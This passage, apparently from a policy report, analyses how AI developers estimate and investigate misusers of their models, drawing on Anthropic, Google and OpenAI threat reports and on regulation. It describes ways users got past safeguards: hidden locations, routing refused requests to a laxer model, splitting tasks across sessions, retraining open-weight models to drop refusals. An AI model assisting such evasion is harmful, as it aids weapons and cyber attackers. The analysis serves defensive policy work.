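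A rough answer may be enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. An agency that couldn't defend a precise figure for biological plots might be willing to give a band. In the invented example with a tolerance of 50 deaths, the risk reaches that tolerance at 1.25 attempts a year. A band of "less than one attempt a year" would therefore be enough to show that the risk is within the tolerance, but "between one and ten" would not, because it includes values on both sides of 1.25.

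### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Most frontier safety policies avoid this calculation by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Testers then only have to find out whether the model has reached the level. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber, for example, covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whoever is directing it. Google DeepMind's, by contrast, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and nobody can strictly work out expected harm without some idea of how many people would attack.

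A purely technical threshold also depends on an assumption about attackers, even if the company never writes that assumption down. In the invented example, a company that tolerates 50 deaths a year and tightens its safeguards when success rises by 0.4 percentage points is acting as if there were about 1.25 attempts a year. If it expected far fewer attempts, it could wait for a more capable model before tightening them. A company that sets a threshold for help to novices has in effect judged that enough novices would try for their success to matter. The threshold doesn't change if a new terrorist movement appears and the number of willing attackers triples.

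This may be sensible when the possible harm is enormous. If one successful attack could kill millions, almost any plausible number of attempts would justify strict safeguards, and estimating the number would be a waste of time. Capability tests are also easier for outsiders to repeat. Anterola and colleagues themselves propose a capability threshold for cyber. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model could complete the whole 32-step simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They say this rule would stand even if their dollar figures were wrong.

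In April 2026 that rule would have applied to two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten tries. OpenAI classed it as High and restricted some of its uses. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber, so the company held the model back on its own judgement, not under its policy. Under a shared threshold, the two models would have been treated alike without anyone having to agree on the number of criminals.

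Murray and colleagues object that companies using capability thresholds never measure the risk itself, so they can't tell how far their safeguards reduce it or whether the safeguards are sufficient. A company that has crossed a threshold knows that it must do something, but to know whether it has done enough, it must estimate how much harm remains, which depends on the number of attackers.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses a way to combine the two approaches, in which regulators would set the level of risk that society will accept and companies would work out the matching capability thresholds. A public body would then decide how many deaths are acceptable, as it arguably should. But companies would still need to estimate the number of attempted attacks to convert the risk level into a capability threshold. If the limit were 50 deaths a year and each successful attack killed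 10,000 people, a company that expected ten attempts a year would have to act when its model raised the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. Under the same limit, a company that expected one attempt a decade could wait until the rise reached 5 points, a threshold a hundred times higher.

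## What companies can see of their users, and whether they can read intent

A company that wants to know how many people might misuse its model can start with its own users. It has their prompts, payment details and IP addresses. The misuse reports that the largest developers publish are the best evidence so far of how well a private company can assess threat actors. The developers' investigators can often describe in detail what someone did with a model, but they have much more trouble working out what the person intended.

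### How investigators trace an account

An investigation often begins when a classifier flags a request. An investigator then reads whatever conversations the company has kept and looks for other accounts that the same person may control. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives examples of the clues investigators find. The operator of one account, which had drafted a grant application for research on pox viruses, logged in through the same proxies (servers that hide a user's location) as a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Some users reveal identifying details themselves. A French-speaking extortionist left the address of one of their own servers exposed, and someone buying goods for Russian defence customers told Claude that they were a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau.

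Payment records can help too, so careful groups disguise them. According to Anthropic, people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts using virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set.

Investigators also use published research on known hacking groups, and Anthropic shares leads with other developers. When it found a network of fake dating apps that used several companies' models, it told the other companies, which could then search their own records for the operators.

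Finally, the team has to decide who it thinks the user is, and how sure it is. Anthropic's conclusions vary a good deal in how much they commit to:

| Operation | Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on Ukrainian and other European governments | a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets, working methods, other researchers' reports | consistent with a known Russian state group |
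| Theft and extortion aimed at software companies | similar methods and aims across separate groups of accounts | suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective |
| Software for an armed drone swarm | nine linked accounts, eight of them used only for ordinary freelance work; ties to a Russian university | a small freelance team, not a state body |
| Design of an anti-torpedo weapon | Chinese-language documents meant for a defence manufacturer | someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but no particular organisation |

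The drone team claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, there is little difference between this freelance team and a state project. Bank records would be better evidence of state funding than any number of prompts.

Anthropic wrote that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can now use AI to do the work of whole teams.

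### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven subjects: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical. The report is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common they are.

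The conventional weapons cases best show what a developer can learn about its users. Anthropic describes six, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Volz noted in a New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the context points clearly to the Houthi militia. Anthropic knew that the group had test-fired a rocket and that the test had apparently failed, because the group asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. An intelligence agency might have needed a satellite or an informant to learn this.

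Even so, Anthropic said it had only a limited view of the whole programme. It had no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service, and the group had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude. After the ban, Anthropic would probably learn much less about what the group did next.

Investigators often have to read many conversations together to see a user's purpose. The group in Yemen split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the project. The Moscow buyer asked for price quotes and supplier lists, and each request looked mundane on its own. In the dating-app case, a studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

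Anthropic is vaguer about what it passed to governments. It wrote that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". For the rocket group, it mentions "public- and private-sector partners". It specifically mentions telling government authorities about only one of the biological cases. It doesn't name the agencies or report what they did with the information, so an outsider can't tell whether the agencies already knew what the company had found.

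### Five biological cases

Someone who asks for help with a missile's guidance system leaves little doubt about the purpose. Intent is harder to judge in biology, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for such dual-use research, and concluded that it could not tell what any of them intended.

One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists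 in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models restricted the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical.

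A user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire application for pox virus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to understand how a virus could be made weaker, and the classifier let it through, although Anthropic thought the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger.

In one of the remaining two cases, a researcher built a collection of venom components, with software to improve on them, for the stated purpose of finding painkillers and antidepressants. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with either project. The company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, while these were trained scientists working on new compounds.

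Only the developer could see the request for vagueness. An official who read the finished progress reports would not have known that the author had deliberately left things out. Anthropic argues from such cases that AI companies will keep gaining knowledge of real-world threats that governments lack. That seems right, but a developer can know that a scientist hid something without knowing why. The scientist might have been hiding a weapon, or protecting an unpublished result from competitors.

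Anthropic gave two reasons why intent is hard to read from conversations. The first is that people who announce that they want to hurt someone tend to be less sophisticated, so a filter for stated malice works best on the people least able to do harm. The second is that scientists may not know what their work is for. Thousands of researchers worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If Biopreparat's junior staff had used a chatbot, a company that read their intentions perfectly would have cleared nearly all of them.

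Anthropic still closed the accounts it had found. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that a military institution doing such work was concerning. This is a defensible way to choose customers, because a company can reverse a mistaken ban, while a scientist it wrongly allows to stay might, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic.

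The bans also rested partly on a rule that doesn't require judging intent. Anthropic wrote that it closed the accounts in both toxin cases because the users had evaded its restrictions on where people may use Claude. That rule would give no grounds for banning a scientist with the same project at a university in a permitted country.

Closing an account also may not stop the research. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days under new identities. The research went on, and Claude later helped to edit some of its written results. In three of the five cases, the pox virus case and both toxin cases, Claude gave substantial help before anyone intervened. For these cases, the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) is too generous in saying that the company had blocked attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

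### Alarmed and sceptical readers

Two former officials who read the report before its release found it alarming. Andrew Weber, who was responsible for the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Anthropic, however, wrote of the scientists that it did "not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld their names partly because naming them could endanger them.

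Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, collected more sceptical reactions. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He added that a military institute's involvement did not imply a weapons programme, since the US military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops. An anonymous AI and biosecurity expert thought the users could be legitimate researchers getting round geographic blocks to get help that their American and European colleagues already had.

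The secrecy is perhaps the strongest sign that something was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. NBC News, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in each case Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate steps to hide identity and location, or both. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can indicate a weapons program. But under Anthropic's rules, anyone in a banned country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they want it for.

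Koblentz also listed what he would need to know before linking research to a weapons programme: the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the money, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. A company could look up the publications and often the institution, but it depends on others to know whether a country has an active programme. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, a military virologist in one of those countries deserves more suspicion than one elsewhere. Anthropic did not publish the countries, though, so readers can't apply this test.

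The result is disappointing for threat-actor assessment. Anthropic had thousands of messages from some of these users, yet it still can't say how many of the five cases, from none to all, involved a would-be weapon maker. It could decide whom to ban without knowing this, but it could not use the cases to supply the number of attackers in a risk estimate.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

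Reading intent is easier in cybercrime, where people ask for help with stolen passwords or with a network they have already broken into. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned more accounts than this, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They counted 13,873 uses of 482 techniques.

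Guru and colleagues then gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: what they knew about the actor, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. Many risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted a beginner who accidentally produced a dangerous tool to get a substantial score despite having no malicious intent. They also wanted to flag a criminal who had built working malware but had not yet used it. They explain that the scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed, so a developer can't use them as probabilities in a risk estimate.

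The share of actors with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. They also write that the number of actors is growing, but a selection of well-documented cases can't show that.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. To avoid counting skill twice, the researchers removed it from the risk score. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used correlated about as weakly, at 0.27. Whether someone used the chatbot, a coding tool or a direct connection to the model also made little difference.

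The likely reason is that the model now supplies much of the skill. Beginners used to be easy to recognize because they failed at anything complicated. The median actor in the study used 16 techniques, which the researchers think might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

How actors used the model was more informative. Most wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. A suspected state-sponsored group had the highest score, 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out most of an operation by itself.

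These findings have two limitations. The score already includes the model's contribution and the potential damage, so people who use Claude inside a victim's network are likely to score highly almost by definition. The study also covers only people whom Anthropic caught. If highly skilled attackers are better at hiding, the most dangerous of them may be missing, which would make skill look less important than it is. The findings still help a company decide which flagged accounts to investigate first, and they are evidence against any threat profile that treats low skill as a sign of low risk.

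### Ten accounts in a million

Biology has far fewer confirmed cases than cybercrime, and that rarity creates a problem that even a very good filter can't solve. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a million accounts use a model for biology and ten of them belong to people who want to make a weapon. A filter catches 99 per cent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 10 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged account is malicious is

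$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand.

Follow-up can improve this greatly. Suppose that investigators apply further checks to the flagged accounts, each as accurate as the filter and each using different evidence:

| Stage | Malicious accounts remaining | Harmless accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts doing biology | 10 | 999,990 |
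| After the filter | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| After one further check | 9.8 | 100 |
| After two further checks | 9.7 | 1 |

Independent evidence is hard to get. A second classifier that reads the same conversation will tend to make the same mistakes, so it may remove few of the false alarms. Checking someone's employer or publications would add new information, but at half an hour per account, checking 10,000 accounts would take 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year.

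A company can also start with a group that it expects to contain a higher share of malicious users. Anthropic did something like this when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If 1,000 accounts at such institutions included five of the ten malicious ones, the filter would flag about five malicious accounts and ten harmless ones, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. But this search would miss the other five, and someone has to know which institutions to include.

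The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. Refusing to answer one question would annoy 10,000 biologists, most of whom would find the answer elsewhere. Banning them all would damage research, and sending 10,000 names to the police would make the ten that mattered hard to find.

Investigating flagged accounts more thoroughly can't reveal the malicious users whom the filter missed. A developer measures the 99 per cent catch rate on test examples, because it has almost no real biological attackers to test on. If the filter caught only five of the ten malicious users, it would flag about 10,005 accounts instead of 10,010, and nobody would notice the difference. Even if investigators judged every flagged account correctly, they would find five malicious users and have no way of knowing about the other five.

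Follow-up also cannot settle intent when the evidence lies outside the conversation. If two virologists at similar laboratories sent a model identical questions, one to develop a vaccine and the other a weapon, reading their conversations more carefully would not show which was which. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the toxin cases, and now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which consider the person and the institution as well as the request. These programmes would keep out most people without credentials, but would be less effective against a state laboratory with strong credentials.

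### What Google and OpenAI can see

Google, which makes the Gemini models, is better placed than most developers to see what happens outside a chat window because it also runs a large cloud business and owns the security firm Mandiant. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's threat tracker drew on Mandiant's cases, Gemini and the group's own research. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reported in February that Google's view had improved as it found links between misuse of Gemini and activity elsewhere. Google could recognise that one Gemini user who was researching people to approach belonged to APT42, an Iranian group it already tracked. A company that saw only the prompts might have taken the same person for a recruiter.

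A cloud company can also notice when an intruder is using a customer's account. SecurityBrief described an attacker who got into a victim's cloud account with a stolen access token, then switched on AI services and tried to obtain more computing power. The developer of any model the attacker ran there might see only a business using its own account.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Its main news was an attack that ran without human help. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system exploited flaws that already had fixes. In September, Google had not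 seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, so a threat profile written that month would have been out of date by the end of the autumn.

Conspicuous traces in a victim's network help Mandiant, but they don't help a developer whose model the attackers didn't use. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) described attackers using openly available software that divides an attack among several AI agents once the user has chosen a target and an aim. No developer gets a list of the people who have downloaded such software.

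A security business can also track outcomes. Kidwai reported that attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. These figures don't show how much of the rise was due to AI, but developers need outcome data like this to check their estimates, and they can't get it from prompts alone.

Google's advantage is mostly confined to cyber. Companies call Mandiant when they discover a break-in, which leaves files and logs to examine. Nobody calls in investigators after someone fails to grow a pathogen in a rented room. Even with a wider security business, Anthropic would probably have learned little more about its five biological cases.

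OpenAI has a narrower view and acknowledges this. On the page introducing its February 2026 report, it wrote that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", and that a Chinese influence operator it had investigated used more than one AI model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could read the prompts but would have had to look outside its own systems for the videos.

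Public posts can show a company some of what its users do outside its product. OpenAI's full February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, reproduces a Facebook reply from a "pig butchering" network, a type of fraud in which scammers build trust before taking a victim's money. Investigators could see both a scammer's use of ChatGPT and some of the public messages used to attract victims. Once a victim replied and the conversation became private, OpenAI would normally see it only if the scammers pasted it into ChatGPT.

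### What stays out of sight

The largest gap in what companies can see is open-weight models, whose developers have no user accounts to monitor. Some people combine a model they run themselves with a commercial one. A China-based researcher who built software for planning attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model on a private network, and Anthropic could see only the part of the work done with Claude. A group that wanted to stay hidden could ask Claude harmless programming questions and use the private model for everything sensitive.

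A company also can't see what users ask rival models, and stricter filters can send more requests to those models. The chikungunya platform's developer tested the service to make sure that requests Claude would reject went to a more permissive model. Gounder noted that Anthropic did not identify this other model or say whether it answered. Anthropic had a record of what its own filter blocked, but unless the other model's developer also investigated, it's possible that nobody knows what help the scientists got.

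Developers also agree not to keep some customers' conversations, an arrangement called zero data retention that many businesses want. The chikungunya platform used such a service, and its customers continued to reach Claude this way even after the first bans. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later will have no conversations to review. Anthropic now argues that identifying biological misuse requires keeping at least some data. Privacy advocates such as CDT will probably want it to limit that retention.

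A developer cannot see what people do away from the model, such as buying equipment or practising a technique. It also misses malicious users whose requests give no reasonable grounds for suspicion. A trained microbiologist planning an attack may need only help with statistics and a little troubleshooting, and a filter that flagged those questions would flag too many legitimate users to be usable.

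Finally, accounts are a poor way to count people. Anthropic traced more than 3,500 of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts to what was, in effect, one actor. The account behind the pox virus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. According to Anthropic, another Chinese AI company, Moonshot, secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, so some of the people whose prompts reached Anthropic didn't know they were using its model. An investigator can sometimes sort out these cases one by one. But a developer that bans 1,000 accounts can't report that it has found 1,000 threat actors, and it can't reliably estimate from that figure how many it has missed.

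## Staff, money and expertise across developers

Most of what the public knows about the misuse of AI models comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which can afford to pay investigators. Smaller developers may have nobody who does this work. If assessing threat actors is hard mainly because developers lack staff and money, regulators could help small developers or ask less of them, and leave the large companies to manage by themselves. That approach won't be enough if the large companies also lack something the work requires.

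### What the work costs

In March 2026 OpenAI advertised a job investigating threats to national security at $230,400 to $425,000 a year, plus equity (OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026)). In another advertisement, *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)*, the company sought someone to look for users trying to develop or deliver biological and chemical weapons. A team leader in the department these investigators would join told an OpenAI audience that the department deals with scammers and paedophiles as well as states that meddle in elections.

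Five national security investigators would cost between $1.2 million and $2.1 million a year in base pay. That is less than half a per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 6 to 11 per cent for one with revenue of $20 million. A university group that trains a model on a research grant could probably not hire even one investigator.

Leading companies can also attract people who have done similar work elsewhere. Anthropic's Jacob Klein previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and managed strategic threat intelligence at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile.

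Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the number of its investigators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, audited nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked them how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, gave a number ("10+"). Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round the model's safeguards. Z.ai didn't say whether anyone on the team investigates users.

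The audit's evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, shows how far apart developers are:

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who investigate misuse | specialist teams, size not public | not public | not public |
| Biological and chemical tests of the flagship model | yes | no details | none reported |
| Outside safety tests before release | yes, some by government institutes | none | none reported |
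| Controlled uplift trials | earlier models only | none reported | none reported |

The audit leaves out academic groups, and there seem to be no comparable figures for them.

There also appears to be no public figure for the cost of an expert red-team exercise or a controlled uplift trial, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7. If each worked 40 hours at $200 an hour (both figures are invented), their fees would come to $88,000. An uplift trial needs more people, including a control group. If 100 volunteers each worked 160 hours at $30 an hour (also invented figures), their wages would come to $480,000, not counting the laboratory and supervisors. A leading company could easily pay for both. A university group might manage the red team if biologists at the university agreed to help, but probably not the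 trial.

Yet the audit found no uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models, even those whose developers could easily afford one. Anthropic had run two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI has mentioned none since the report it published with GPT-5. Developers may be shorter of time than of money, because new models can come out before the longer laboratory studies finish.

### Which developers test at all

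A developer that hasn't tested its model for dangerous capabilities can't say much about who would benefit from misusing it. The Future of Life Institute found published biological or chemical tests and cyber tests for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found neither kind of test for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai published GLM-5's score for finding software flaws as a measure of the model's skill rather than its danger.

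These companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The institute relies mainly on public documents, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return its survey. The Chinese companies are also under less pressure to publish, because no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses these risks yet.

Among companies that test their models, some focus much more on the attacker than others. Google has asked its models open-ended questions from the standpoint of hypothetical attackers with different resources, equipment and intent. Meta brought in four outside organisations, among them the biosecurity group SecureBio, for work that included threat modelling and experimental design. xAI published mostly scores on standard benchmarks, which don't vary with the attacker.

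The gap between the highest and lowest grades widened in the six months before the audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave DeepSeek and xAI a D overall. By the following summer both had fallen to an F, and Mistral, graded for the first time, also got an F. Anthropic stayed at the top with a C+. The grades also cover whistleblowing, privacy and other matters, so they are only a rough guide to testing.

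A lack of money doesn't explain the differences. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, and xAI has raised billions of dollars, but a reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, pointed out that Meta released its most advanced models as open-weight in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety policy. A year later, Meta published detailed biological, chemical and cyber results for Muse Spark. It could have afforded such work in 2025. Companies like these have too little reason to do it, and lighter duties would give them even less.

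### Why open-weight developers have the hardest task

A company that sells access to its model can start with a poor assessment of threat actors and improve it by watching its users. It can also ban some of them, tighten its filters, and withdraw the model if misuse becomes serious. An open-weight developer has only one chance, before release, to assess everyone who might ever download the model.

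In the earlier invented example, a model added 40 deaths per attempted attack. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year. If a company notices the problem and withdraws the model after six months, the model will have added 20 deaths on average. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so it would add 40 a year for as long as attackers found it useful, or 200 over five years. If the number of attempts doubled every year, there would be 31 attempts over those five years and 1,240 added deaths. The open-weight developer therefore needs to forecast how the number of attackers will change, which is harder than estimating how many there are now.

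This calculation is too pessimistic if better models soon become available to everyone. Once an attacker can download a stronger model, the older one adds no risk. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were roughly 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. But a developer who releases a model on the assumption that a rival will soon release a better one is relying on the rival's decision. If the rival reasons the same way, both will release their models without anyone having judged the danger of either.

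Open-weight developers can't rely on safeguards. People who download a model can cheaply retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. The developer therefore has to consider what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them further on biological and cyber tasks, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with them. This kind of test lets a developer plan for a very capable attacker without predicting who will misuse the model, but it takes computing power and specialists that a small group may not have.

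Several major open-weight developers publish nothing about who might misuse their models. A company would normally describe the attackers it has in mind in a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no such framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai.

One company's caution may also achieve little if another publishes a similar model. Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high CBRN risk. That July, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but the public had no way to tell.

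### What SIIA and GovAI researchers asked of NIST

Developers raised the problem of resources when NIST asked for comments on its first draft. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, asked NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice it recommended and to label a practice "aspirational" where no guidance existed. SIIA mentioned Colorado's AI law and worried that legislators and other authorities might copy NIST's voluntary practices and make them compulsory before anyone knew how to carry them out.

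SIIA didn't mention counting malicious actors, but its complaint fits that recommendation well because NIST gives no method for doing it. The label "aspirational" would be less fair to threat profiles, which several companies already write. A company that didn't want to write one could use the label as a reason to skip it.

SIIA also wanted NIST to avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers" and spread the work along the supply chain. Whether people misuse a model depends partly on the companies that build products with it or host it, and those companies see users whom the original developer doesn't. This argument is good when people use an open-weight model through another company's app, but it doesn't cover an attacker who runs the model on their own computer, with no other company in between.

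In their comments on the same NIST draft, Schuett, Williams and three colleagues, mostly at GovAI, instead wanted each developer's duties to depend on how much risk its models create and on its ability to comply. Developers that used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model would do the most, including writing a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Developers below that threshold could prepare "fewer and less detailed threat profiles". The researchers estimated that at least 180 models already met the part of NIST's definition that concerns size and training method, so the draft could have frightened many developers whose models posed little danger.

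Schuett and colleagues would not exempt open-weight developers. They asked for fuller risk assessments before a highly capable model is released, and thought developers should not release the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. That limit would make the developer's job safer and easier, because a developer can worry less about how many attackers exist if its model adds nothing to what people can already do with other models.

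Their two criteria, risk and resources, can conflict. A ten-person group might train a model as dangerous as a large company's, which would justify a full assessment, but have only enough resources for a short one. The treatment of open models suggests the researchers would put risk first. If so, someone else would have to do part of the group's assessment or pay for it.

### Where the law draws the line

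California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The others must still publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue is therefore exempt from the duties most likely to make it think about attackers.

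The EU's threshold is lower and doesn't depend on income. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, whether or not its weights are open. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Small and medium-sized signatories to the Code of Practice still have to assess the risk, but they may get relief from some reporting and can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Any signatory can go without outside evaluators if it has made reasonable efforts to find them and found none.

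Thresholds based on computing power become less strict as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. It would be just as useful to an attacker but would fall well below California's threshold, and after about 27 months it would fall below the EU's too. Schuett and colleagues called computing power a good but imperfect proxy for capability.

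### Sharing the work

Small developers could do more if they didn't each have to start from nothing. The Frontier Model Forum already shares some costs among its member companies. It coordinated and helped pay for an uplift trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did practical laboratory work using either several AI models or only the internet. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trial produced evidence about more than one company's products.

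The Frontier Model Forum also collects expertise. For its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), it consulted experts from its member companies and elsewhere about AI agents that operate specialised biological software. The brief separates non-experts, who might manage work that used to need long training, from experts, who might want help that also makes them harder to detect. Any developer can read it and use those two classes as a starting point. But the brief doesn't estimate how many people are in either class, or specify budgets for them that a tester could use.

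In another brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as a way to pool knowledge that individual companies may lack. It suggests drawing on cybersecurity, where threat intelligence is more mature. The companies that most need this shared knowledge are probably outside the forum, and members can pool only what at least one of them knows. The forum also wrote that "no single entity" can manage the risks of agents and biological tools, and it wanted governments involved.

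### Would attackers choose the exempt developers?

One objection to lighter duties for weak developers is that attackers will go to whichever developer checks least. Some users already go to developers that check less, as the chikungunya platform did with requests that Claude would refuse.

Plenty of evidence shows that attackers also use the best-defended models, including the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an activist hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each used Claude against multiple victims. They accepted a higher chance of a ban, presumably because they wanted a stronger model. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who use its models, and nobody knows what share of all attackers they are, because the developers with the fewest checks produce the least evidence.

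Whether an exemption matters depends on how much the exempt model helps an attacker compared with a leading model whose safeguards are on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading model would raise an attacker's chance of success to 0.5 per cent without its filters, but only to 0.2 per cent with them. An attacker would then do better with an exempt open-weight model that raises the chance to 0.3 per cent, even though that model is less capable. Stronger filters on the leading model would not stop that attacker. If the exempt model raised the chance to only 0.1 per cent, exempting it would do little harm.

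As leading companies improve their safeguards, less capable models become attractive to attackers, so exemptions are safe only at lower levels of capability. But the laws' fixed computing limits exempt increasingly capable models each year. Exemptions based on revenue are even worse, because the developer's revenue doesn't matter to an attacker.

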